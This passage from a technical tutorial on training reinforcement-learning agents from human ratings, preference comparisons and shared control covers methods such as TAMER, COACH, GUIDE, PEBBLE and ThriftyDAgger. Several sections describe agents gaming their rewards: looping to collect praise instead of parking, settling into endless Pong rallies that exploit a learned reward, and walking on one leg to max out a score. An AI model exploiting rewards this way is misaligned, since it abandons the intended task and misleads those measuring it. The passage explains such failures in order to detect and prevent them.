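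| Method | Hardest 1% of segments | Hardest 10% | All segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC had 38 per cent fewer failures than MGAIL and 55 per cent fewer than cloning. Over all segments, though, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and made more progress. BC-SAC's lower progress is a drawback, but adding a small reward for progress made up much of the shortfall without making the driving much less safe.

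The simulator also distorts the comparison. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the agent's car because the agent was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers might have braked. For MGAIL, 6 of 40 failures were of this kind, so the test probably understates how safe BC-SAC is.

Systems from 2026 still combine copying with reward and keep the policy close to the clone. *Apollo World* (2026) penalises collisions and near misses, but its loss also includes two copying terms and a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier version of the policy. *AXE* (2026) goes further by freezing all 48.3 million parameters of its cloned policy and using reinforcement learning to adjust only about half a million parameters in small added layers. This protects what the policy has copied, but its planner chooses among 8,192 paths taken from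 recorded driving, so reward cannot teach it a tight U-turn that isn't among them.

Trial and error also takes a lot of computation for policies that drive from camera images, because every step needs a rendered picture. *OPTED* (2026) therefore returns to DAgger-style labelling, but replaces the person with a teacher program that needs no rendering. By contrast, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* makes reinforcement learning the main source of driving skill. Its cloned comparison policy drove straight into a slowing car ahead, because such moments were rare in the recorded data, while the policy trained by self-play braked and then went round. Across the whole evaluation, the cloned policy's collisions happened at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play policy.

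Adding examples of recovery takes less work, but the examples have to match the policy's own mistakes. *LaWanle* (2026) trained driving policies on recovery data and found that they coped better when the simulator pushed the car off course. But on 57 turns without a push, the retrained policies left the road 6 to 11 times, compared with once for the control.

### How many demonstrations, and how failure shows

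There is no formula for how many demonstrations an agent needs. Goecks and colleagues had four people train a simulated drone to land on a small platform. Policies cloned from the demonstrations succeeded in 54 per cent of landings after 8 demonstrations and in 76 per cent after 20. Driving in varied traffic takes far more data. If reinforcement learning follows, the demonstrations only have to lead the agent to the reward, so a few good ones may be enough, as the 22 used for the robot hand suggest.

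A practical way to test whether more demonstrations would help is to train separate policies on, say, 5, 10 and 20 of them and run each policy unaided at least 100 times. Even with 100 runs, a success rate near 76 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences mean little. If success is still rising at 20 demonstrations, more will probably help. If it has levelled off too low, as in the kart game, the next demonstrations should start from the states in which the policy fails. The choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. Lu and colleagues' cloned policy failed on 9.7 per cent of the hardest segments when trained on all the data, but on 5.8 per cent when trained on the hardest tenth.

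Distribution shift typically shows up as a low training loss together with early crashes. The loss on held-out demonstrations won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same kinds of state as the training data. Starting the policy at various points along a recorded drive can confirm it. If the policy drives well at first from each point and then drifts away, it needs data from its own mistakes, or reinforcement learning.

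A training loss that stays high suggests a different problem. The demonstrators may contradict one another, or they may be reacting to something that the agent's state doesn't include, such as a sound. Collecting more data of the same kind won't fix either problem.

The value estimates of a critic trained on demonstrations also need monitoring. The example car earns at most 1 per step apart from the bonus at the end, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return cannot exceed 10. If the critic's estimate for some action is 40, it is extrapolating beyond its data.

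## Training with ratings and comparisons

After people rate the agent's behaviour or compare clips of it, the program must use their judgements to update the agent. The right method depends on what people mean by their scores, which is harder to tell than it seems.

### When praise becomes the goal

Using a person's scores directly as the reward can create the same kind of loophole that rewarded the example car for weaving. Suppose a person teaches the car to park by giving 1 for each step towards the parking bay and −0.5 for each step away from it, and the attempt ends when the car is in the bay. From three steps away, parking gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Rolling one step forward and one step back forever gives 2.89, so the car gets a higher return by never parking.

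Each of those scores was sensible, but their sum can be higher for an agent that repeats a loop with more praise than blame than for one that finishes the task. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops *positive reward cycles*. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the example of an agent that should patrol the edge of a room. If it gets praise at each corner and blame for crossing the middle, it will learn to stand in one corner, where it keeps getting praise.

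A score of −1 for each step away from the bay would remove the incentive for the parking loop. But Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that people tend to give positive scores, so such loops are likely. They found that tasks with a goal and an end needed a low discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$, parking is worth 1.75 and shuffling back and forth only 1. But a low discount factor also makes the agent short-sighted, so a crash ten steps ahead counts for almost nothing.

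Removing the end of the task also helps, because finishing no longer cuts off future praise. Knox and Stone report in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* that this reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. However, positive scores still caused trouble in endless tasks when the program updated states near the agent more often than distant ones.

### Predicting the score: TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an earlier method by the same two researchers, ignores future scores. It trains a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to predict the score a person would give action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In the parking example, the agent compares 1 for rolling forward with −0.5 for rolling back, so the car goes forward every time and parks, even though the person's scores are the same as before.

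TAMER works only if people have already considered an action's consequences when they score it, an assumption that Karalus and Lindner (2021) spell out in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*. For example, to reverse into a parking bay, a car first has to drive past it. A person can teach this to a TAMER agent by praising it for driving past, but not by scoring only how close the car is to the bay.

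Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the original linear model with a neural network, so that the agent could learn from images. For a table of predictions, their update would be

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\, w\,\big[\,h - \hat{H}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the person's score and $w$ is the probability that the person was scoring this particular step. If the prediction for braking is 0.2 and the person scores braking as 1, then with $w = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the prediction rises to 0.28. The update resembles the temporal-difference update without the term for the next state, so it does not pass praise from later steps back to earlier ones.

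The weight $w$ is necessary because people score what they saw a moment ago. Warnell and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds and applied each score to all the steps in that window. The original TAMER instead matched the score to a weighted sum of its predictions for the recent steps. It also learned from each step only once, whereas Deep TAMER stored the scores in a replay buffer and reused them.

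Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes on the Atari game Bowling, after a 10-minute practice session. Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after about 7 minutes. Neither the original TAMER nor two standard reinforcement learning methods learned anything useful from the same images in 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also outscored DQfD, which learns from demonstrations.

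Warnell and colleagues tested this method on only one game, Bowling, which suits it unusually well. The game gives its reward only after a roll, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error, but anyone can see whether a roll was good.

### Scoring progress: COACH

TAMER's update treats a score as a fixed property of an action in a state. To test whether people score this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, people set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

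The researchers programmed all the dog's moves in advance. On the first two walks, one group saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, another a "alright" dog that took an unnecessarily long way round, and the third a "good" dog that took the shortest allowed route. On the third walk, all three groups saw the dog take the long way round. The table shows the scores for the first step of that walk, which was identical in all three groups.

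| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. The scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those after alright and good behaviour, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score resembles an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state:

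$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a')$$

Here $\pi(a'|s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a'$, so $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the agent's own choices.

Suppose the example car is approaching a stopped lorry. Going straight on has a value of 0, braking 6 and changing lane 10. If the car's driving after this moment stays the same, these values stay the same too, but the advantages change as the car learns:

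| Stage | Chance of straight on, braking, changing lane | Average value | Advantage of straight on | Advantage of braking | Advantage of changing lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5.6 | −5.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Late | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.6 | −9.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

Braking is much better than the usual behaviour of a car that tends to drive into the lorry, but worse than that of a car that tends to change lane, so the advantage of braking shrinks and then turns negative as the car learns. The advantage of changing lane also shrinks, from 9.2 to 0.4, because the car now usually does it. This fits earlier observations that people give less feedback as training goes on, although tiredness might explain those observations just as well.

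The dog experiment shows that scores depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that they equal the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet the dogs that had been alright all along received the lowest mean score, perhaps because people were punishing the lack of progress.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the person in the place of the critic. After each score $f$, it changes the policy's weights $\theta$ directly:

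$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more likely. The update moves the weights in this direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the car in the early stage brakes and the person gives a score of 1. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per action and $\alpha = 0.5$, this update raises the chance of braking from 5 to about 11 per cent.

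### Where the two updates differ in practice

Faint praise can make an action less likely under TAMER, whereas any positive score makes it more likely under COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER and many quick rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total of the earlier ones, so it lowered the predicted score for staying still below the one for driving forward.

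COACH also lets a person reward a whole sequence of actions. It keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of the gradients of past actions in which each action's weight is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so with $\lambda = 0.95$, an action from one second earlier counted for about a fifth as much as the latest one. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.9999$ for an especially large reward, which made actions from ten seconds earlier count almost fully.

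The trainer taught the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up in stages. In one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally rewarded the whole trip. One of COACH's inventors did all the training and scored in the way COACH expects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how TAMER and COACH would do with ordinary users.

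Arumugam and colleagues extended the method to neural networks as Deep COACH, which stores and replays stretches of up to ten steps, each ending in a score. Because the policy changes between storage and replay, Deep COACH multiplies each stored step's gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. Deep COACH also favors policies whose action probabilities are close to even, so that a few scores are enough to change what the agent does. Otherwise, a trainer might see no effect and give up.

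In the video game Minecraft, two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Training took fewer than 100 scores and 10 to 15 minutes per task. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but it kept stopping while patrolling, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never regained it.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH behaves when people give the reward for each step, or 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other, instead of the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either kind of feedback because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. With $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth 4 + 5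 = 9, which is less than the 10 for right, but COACH counts left as 14 and chooses it.

Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and doesn't decay the trace. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of score if the person is consistent, though possibly to a policy that is only locally optimal. The proof for right-or-wrong scores also sums them over infinitely many steps. In a task that ends at the goal, the parking loop, which alternates right and wrong steps, would still be worth more than parking (5.3 versus 2.7).

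Karalus and Lindner describe it as an open question whether people naturally score the way TAMER or COACH expects. Their improvement to TAMER lets a person add an explanation to a bad score, such as "turning left would have been better". This sped up learning, especially early on, but the tests used a simulated person.

### Continuous scores on top of the task's reward: GUIDE

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, returned to using scores as reward, but kept the task's own reward as well. A person watches the agent and moves the mouse up and down over a window to show how well it is doing, with no need to click. This gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step, which the program shifts back by a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the task. The agent then learns from the sum

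$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{task}}$$

using DDPG, a standard actor-critic method. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the person's score from the state and action. When the person leaves, this stand-in takes over and the agent keeps training.

The researchers used three tasks in which the agent saw only images. In Bowling, a modified version of the Atari game, it chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it explored a maze it could only partly see, earning 10 for reaching the treasure and losing 1 for every step. In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch another agent in a maze, with the same rewards.

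Fifty adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the method each rated agents for 10 minutes per task, and the stand-in then provided the ratings for another 10. Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG and SAC, which learned from the task's reward alone, and with a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions. For the two maze tasks, they also trained agents on a detailed hand-written reward for exploring and approaching the target, to estimate the best that human ratings could achieve.

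In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's, and GUIDE reached the level of the methods without human input in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, GUIDE beat the adapted Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. The gap with Deep TAMER probably overstates the benefit of GUIDE's way of using scores, because the Deep TAMER agent learned from the scores alone, without the task's reward.

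GUIDE's agents also uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's after only two minutes of ratings. This suggests that people helped mainly by praising exploration before the agent had found any treasure. By the end of training, the two methods explored at a similar rate.

The tasks used in GUIDE prevent agents from wandering around to collect praise, which the parking example suggests could happen with GUIDE's discount factor of 0.99. Each maze step has a reward of -1, so even constant praise only cancels the penalty, while reaching the target still earns 10. Bowling always ends after ten rolls, so an agent can't prolong the game to collect more praise. Anyone adding ratings to a task without a time penalty should first check whether an agent could earn more by delaying than by finishing.

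Before the rating sessions, the participants took six short cognitive tests. These covered lining up objects by eye, reaction speed, predicting where a moving ball would go, rotating shapes mentally, fitting shapes together and recognising a maze from a video. People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents, and the two shape tests were the strongest predictors. In Hide-and-Seek, where the situation changes quickly, reaction speed was also related to the agent's performance.

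### From choices to a reward: the Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two clips contains no number that could serve as a reward. The usual solution is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. It is the noisy-choice model from the section on choosing input, applied to two options. If $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward function, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

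$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one clip. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

In the first of the two earlier clips, the car waits at a red light; in the second, it drives round it. Early in training, the reward network might give the first clip a total reward of 1.5 and the second 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers waiting is then $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{2}) = 0.38$. The person does prefer waiting, so the loss is $-\log 0.38 = 0.97$. Training reduces the loss by raising the rewards for the steps in the first clip and lowering those in the second. Once the totals are 2.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

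The probability depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward for every step doesn't change it if the clips are equally long. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore can't show whether an average step should earn 5 or −5, although this determines whether the agent should prolong an attempt or end it as soon as possible.

### The loop of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this model could train neural networks on tasks much harder than earlier work had attempted. Three processes run at the same time:

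1. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the predicted reward $\hat{r}$.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from what the agent has done and shows them to a person. The person chooses one, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward network learns from all the choices so far.

The program trains several reward networks on different samples of the choices and averages their predictions. It shows people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. The researchers shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. They also removed early endings from the tasks, because stopping an attempt whenever the robot falls reveals part of the goal.

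Hired workers made most of the comparisons after reading one or two sentences about each task. They took three to five seconds per pair, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, the workers' comparisons were between about half as efficient and just as efficient as those from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where the workers' comparisons led to clearly better results, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

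The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved on most of the games but often fell short of those trained on the real score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat a comparable one trained on the real score. Agents rarely overtake by chance in that game, and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each task had only one training run with human choices, so small differences mean little.

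The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. An agent playing Enduro learned to keep its car level with other traffic after about 1,300 comparisons.

They also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. When they trained the reward network on each clip's true total reward instead of on choices between clips, it did much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

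### Getting more from each comparison: PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning because the learned reward keeps changing. An off-policy method would keep old steps in a replay buffer with rewards that the current reward network no longer predicts, so the critic would learn from a mixture of reward functions.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating every reward in the buffer each time the reward network changes. If the network's reward for the detour round the red light falls from 0.4 to −0.6 per step, the rewards stored for all past detours change to −0.6 too. This takes some computation but no human time, and the agent can keep using all its experience.

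Their other addition concerns the first comparisons. An untrained agent twitches at random, and people learn little from choosing between two clips of twitching. PEBBLE therefore starts with a phase without human input, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those the agent has already visited, so the reward is high when few past states are nearby. By the time a person sees the first clips, the agent's movements are more varied and easier to judge.

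On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a simulated person. The method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward with either 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched an agent trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. In tests on a four-legged robot, the exploration phase and the recalculation of rewards each improved PEBBLE's results.

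Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves for behaviours that had no reward. Teaching a backflip took 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017, and teaching the agent to wave a chosen leg took 200. The two backflip figures aren't strictly comparable, because different people decided when the flip was good enough. All of these people knew the method well.

### Turning ratings into comparisons: Pref-GUIDE

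Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, converted the live ratings from GUIDE's 50 participants into comparisons afterwards. They noticed that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Someone might reward wandering through the maze in the first minute but punish it in the ninth, when they expect the agent to head for the treasure. A model trained to stand in for the rater by predicting the raw scores has to fit both responses.

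Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standard stays about the same for five seconds. The ten scores in a five-second window make 45 pairs, and in each pair the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.40 and 0.45 are a tie, while 0.40 and 0.70 are a preference. Pref-GUIDE fits a reward network to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, and this network replaces GUIDE's stand-in once the person has left.

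A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, also deals with differences between people. It trains one reward network per person and uses all 50 networks to compare each pair. The label is the share of votes, so a pair on which 40 of the 50 networks agree would get 0.8 instead of a yes-or-no label. The program then trains the final reward on these labels.

Ji and Chen continued training the agents without a person for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the two maze tasks. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, the single-person version beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With ratings from all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, which suggests that five-second windows can't make up for careless ratings. Voting did best in both groups and beat the hand-written reward in the two mazes. It did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15.

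Removing either the short windows or the ties worsened the results. Merging everyone's data into a single reward network helped in Bowling, but in the mazes, where people's standards conflicted more, it did worse than voting.

The learning curves don't account for the extra human effort that voting requires. Each agent trained with voting uses ratings from 50 people, which at 10 minutes each is more than eight hours per maze task, whereas a GUIDE agent uses 10 minutes from one person. Voting makes most sense when many agents can share the same reward. For a single agent with one careful rater, the five-second windows are more useful.

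### When the agent exploits a learned reward

A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. But the agent searches for whatever gets the most reward, which often leads it to new behaviour. If the reward network overrates behaviour nobody has compared, the agent will probably find it.

Christiano and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by collecting comparisons only at the start of training. In the table tennis game Pong, the reward network then learned to penalize losing a point but not to reward winning one. Some agents settled into endless rallies, returning the ball in the same repeated pattern. Because these agents never lost, the predicted reward did not reveal the problem.

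The typical symptom is that the predicted return keeps rising while an independent measure, such as the game score or the success rate, stays flat or falls. Where no such measure exists, people can compare new clips of the current policy, and the program can check how many of their choices the reward network would have predicted. If the network predicts 90 per cent of the choices between old clips but only 55 per cent between new ones, it is little better than chance at judging the agent's current behaviour. Growing disagreement among several reward networks is another warning sign, though networks trained on the same choices can share mistakes.

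Someone should also watch the agent, because a graph of its score can't show how it behaves. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot had earned the maximum score under a standard hand-written reward while walking on one leg. Another agent, trained with 200 comparisons, walked on both legs.

The main remedy is to keep asking for comparisons throughout training. Christiano and colleagues asked for many at the start and gradually fewer, with the rate falling by about half once the number of steps had doubled. The new comparisons cover the agent's latest ways of exploiting the learned reward. In PEBBLE, they also lower the reward of every similar step already in the buffer, so the critic stops learning from the old, inflated rewards. GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE lack this protection after the person leaves, because their reward networks no longer receive new judgements. The longer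 such an agent trains alone, the more often someone should check its performance on the real task.

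## Arranging who takes control and when

When people can take control of an agent, rather than only rate it or compare clips of it, the program needs a rule for whose action to carry out at each step. This rule determines how much attention people have to give and which situations end up in the training data, whatever learning method is used afterwards.

### Handover and blending

A single formula covers most ways of sharing control:

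$$a_t = I_t\,a_t^{\text{human}} + (1 - I_t)\,a_t^{\text{agent}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the car or robot carries out, and $I_t$ is the person's share of control. In a *full handover*, $I_t$ is always 0 or 1, so either the agent or the person has complete control. Values in between *blend* the two actions. If the agent steers 10 degrees left, the person steers 2 degrees right and $I_t$ is 0.5, the car steers 4 degrees left. Averaging can be dangerous, as in the example of the drivers who passed an obstacle on different sides.

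Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two actions without averaging them. Their program treats the person's input as part of the state and learns a Q-value for every action. It discards the actions that are much worse than the best one, then carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the person's. An action stays in if

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1-\tau)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

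where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in that state and $\tau$ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Take the car approaching a stopped lorry, where going straight on has a value of 0, braking 6 and changing lane 10. With $\tau = 0.5$, an action needs a value of at least 5, so the person can brake or change lane but can't drive into the lorry. With $\tau = 0.3$ it needs at least 7, and the car changes lane whatever the person does.

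Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which they could see the landing site and the program could not. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the program's help than alone. The teams landed more often than the program alone, but they also crashed more often. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) later reported that, with simulated users, its own method had an average landing error of 0.08 metres, compared with at least 0.33 metres for this method and another earlier one.

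Reddy and colleagues designed their program to assist someone who stays at the controls, so it needs the person's input even after training. Full handover of control is usually better for an agent that will eventually act alone, because the data then show who chose each action. It also lets people steer properly. Reddy and colleagues warn that people's input gets worse if a program keeps ignoring it, because people correct themselves by watching the effects of their actions.

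### Who decides

The *gate* is the rule or person that sets $I_t$. There are four main kinds:

| Gate | Attention it takes | Main risk | Control returns to the agent when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides | Constant watching | The person reacts too late | The person lets go |
| The agent asks | Interruptions at unpredictable times | The agent doesn't detect the danger | Doubt and risk fall below set limits |
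| Fixed schedule | Known in advance | The agent has control at a dangerous moment | The person's turn ends |
| Learned module | Little steering, but still some watching | The situation is unlike the module's training data | The recovery ends or the module selects the agent |

Goecks and colleagues used the simplest human gate in their drone experiments. The person held down a gamepad trigger to take over and released it to give control back. HG-DAgger also lets the person decide when to take over, and trains the policy on the demonstrations plus the steps in which the person had control. This avoids DAgger's labelling problem, but the person has to watch the agent constantly.

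A schedule makes the person's workload predictable. In DAgger, for example, the person can control a randomly chosen share of the steps that shrinks each round, from 70 per cent to 49 and then 34. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that choosing at random ignores how dangerous the agent's action is. Random switching also suits people badly, since their steering would work only on the steps that happened to be chosen.

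It makes sense to demonstrate whole attempts first and start supervising once the policy can do part of the task. Four people trained Goecks and colleagues' drone to land with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, or with demonstrations in the first half of training and takeovers in the second. After 20 attempts, policies trained on the mixed schedule landed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for demonstrations alone, and used 38 per cent fewer human steps. Takeovers alone did worst because the untrained policy behaved almost randomly.

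### When the agent asks for help

An agent that asks for help needs a way to measure its uncertainty. Menda and colleagues trained several networks to copy the same expert and measured how much their outputs varied. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees left. The average is 2 and the variance is 0.4. At an unfamiliar junction, they might output 12, 5, 1 and 0 degrees left and 8 degrees right. The average is still 2, but the variance is 42.8, which is a good reason for the agent to hand over control.

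EnsembleDAgger gives the agent control only if this variance is low and the agent's average action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action at every step, which would save a human supervisor no work, but the experts in these experiments were programs. In separate tests of the two conditions on a pendulum, the variance condition kept the agent near familiar states. The closeness condition also gave the agent control in unfamiliar and often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's.

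But a familiar state can still be dangerous. A robot that threads a ring over a peg passes through the same tight spot on every attempt and may fail there each time. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of risk alongside the variance in the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies. A critic estimates the chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state, and the risk is 1 minus that chance. The agent asks for help if either the variance or the risk is above its limit.

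The rule for handing control back to the agent is stricter: the person's action and the agent's must be close, and the risk must be below the median for the states the agent has visited. If the limit for asking is a risk of 0.6 and the median is 0.2, the person keeps control at least until the risk falls below 0.2. With a single limit of 0.6, control could pass back and forth whenever the risk stayed near 0.6.

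The program calculates these limits from a budget that the supervisor chooses. If the budget is requests on 1 per cent of steps, the program sets the limits for variance and risk so that 1 per cent of past states exceed each one. It recalculates them after every attempt, so they adapt as the agent improves. However, the budget controls only how often the agent makes requests, so an agent in danger on 5 per cent of steps would still make them on only 1 or 2 per cent. Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget over time, for instance by allowing more requests during training than after it.

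They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. They compared it with HG-DAgger and with two earlier methods in which the agent asks for help, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. Both of these predict how far the agent's action is from the person's, and LazyDAgger has a stricter limit for handing control back to the agent. The numbers of takeovers and human steps in the table are averages over successful training attempts.

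| Method | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger succeeded only 49 times when either the variance or the risk estimate was removed, so both seem to matter. Its lead over HG-DAgger may be partly due to additional data, because the person supplied about 4,200 steps during training with ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 with HG-DAgger.

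Whether few long takeovers are easier on people than many short ones depends on the cost of switching. Hoque and colleagues define the burden per attempt as

$$B = C\,(L + D)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost to switching in both directions, and $D$ is the length of a takeover, with both times measured in steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger only if each takeover costs the person more than about eight steps of switching time. That is plausible for someone who has to put down other work and figure out what the robot is doing.

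Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once. When an agent-gated method was running, they played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants had no card game under HG-DAgger, but the robots completed fewer tasks than with ThriftyDAgger, probably because one person can't watch three robots properly.

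The robots in this study could wait for help, and with ThriftyDAgger they waited 26 steps on average. A car on a motorway can't wait like this, so a driving agent would have to request help several seconds before the danger or be able to stop safely by itself.

### The learned blocker

A learned gate is a separate program that decides when to interrupt the agent and supplies the replacement action. The idea goes back to *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). For about 4.5 hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe. A network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person for the rest of training. The agent received a penalty for choosing a forbidden action, and the blocker either substituted a safe action or made the agent choose again.

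The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and their death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

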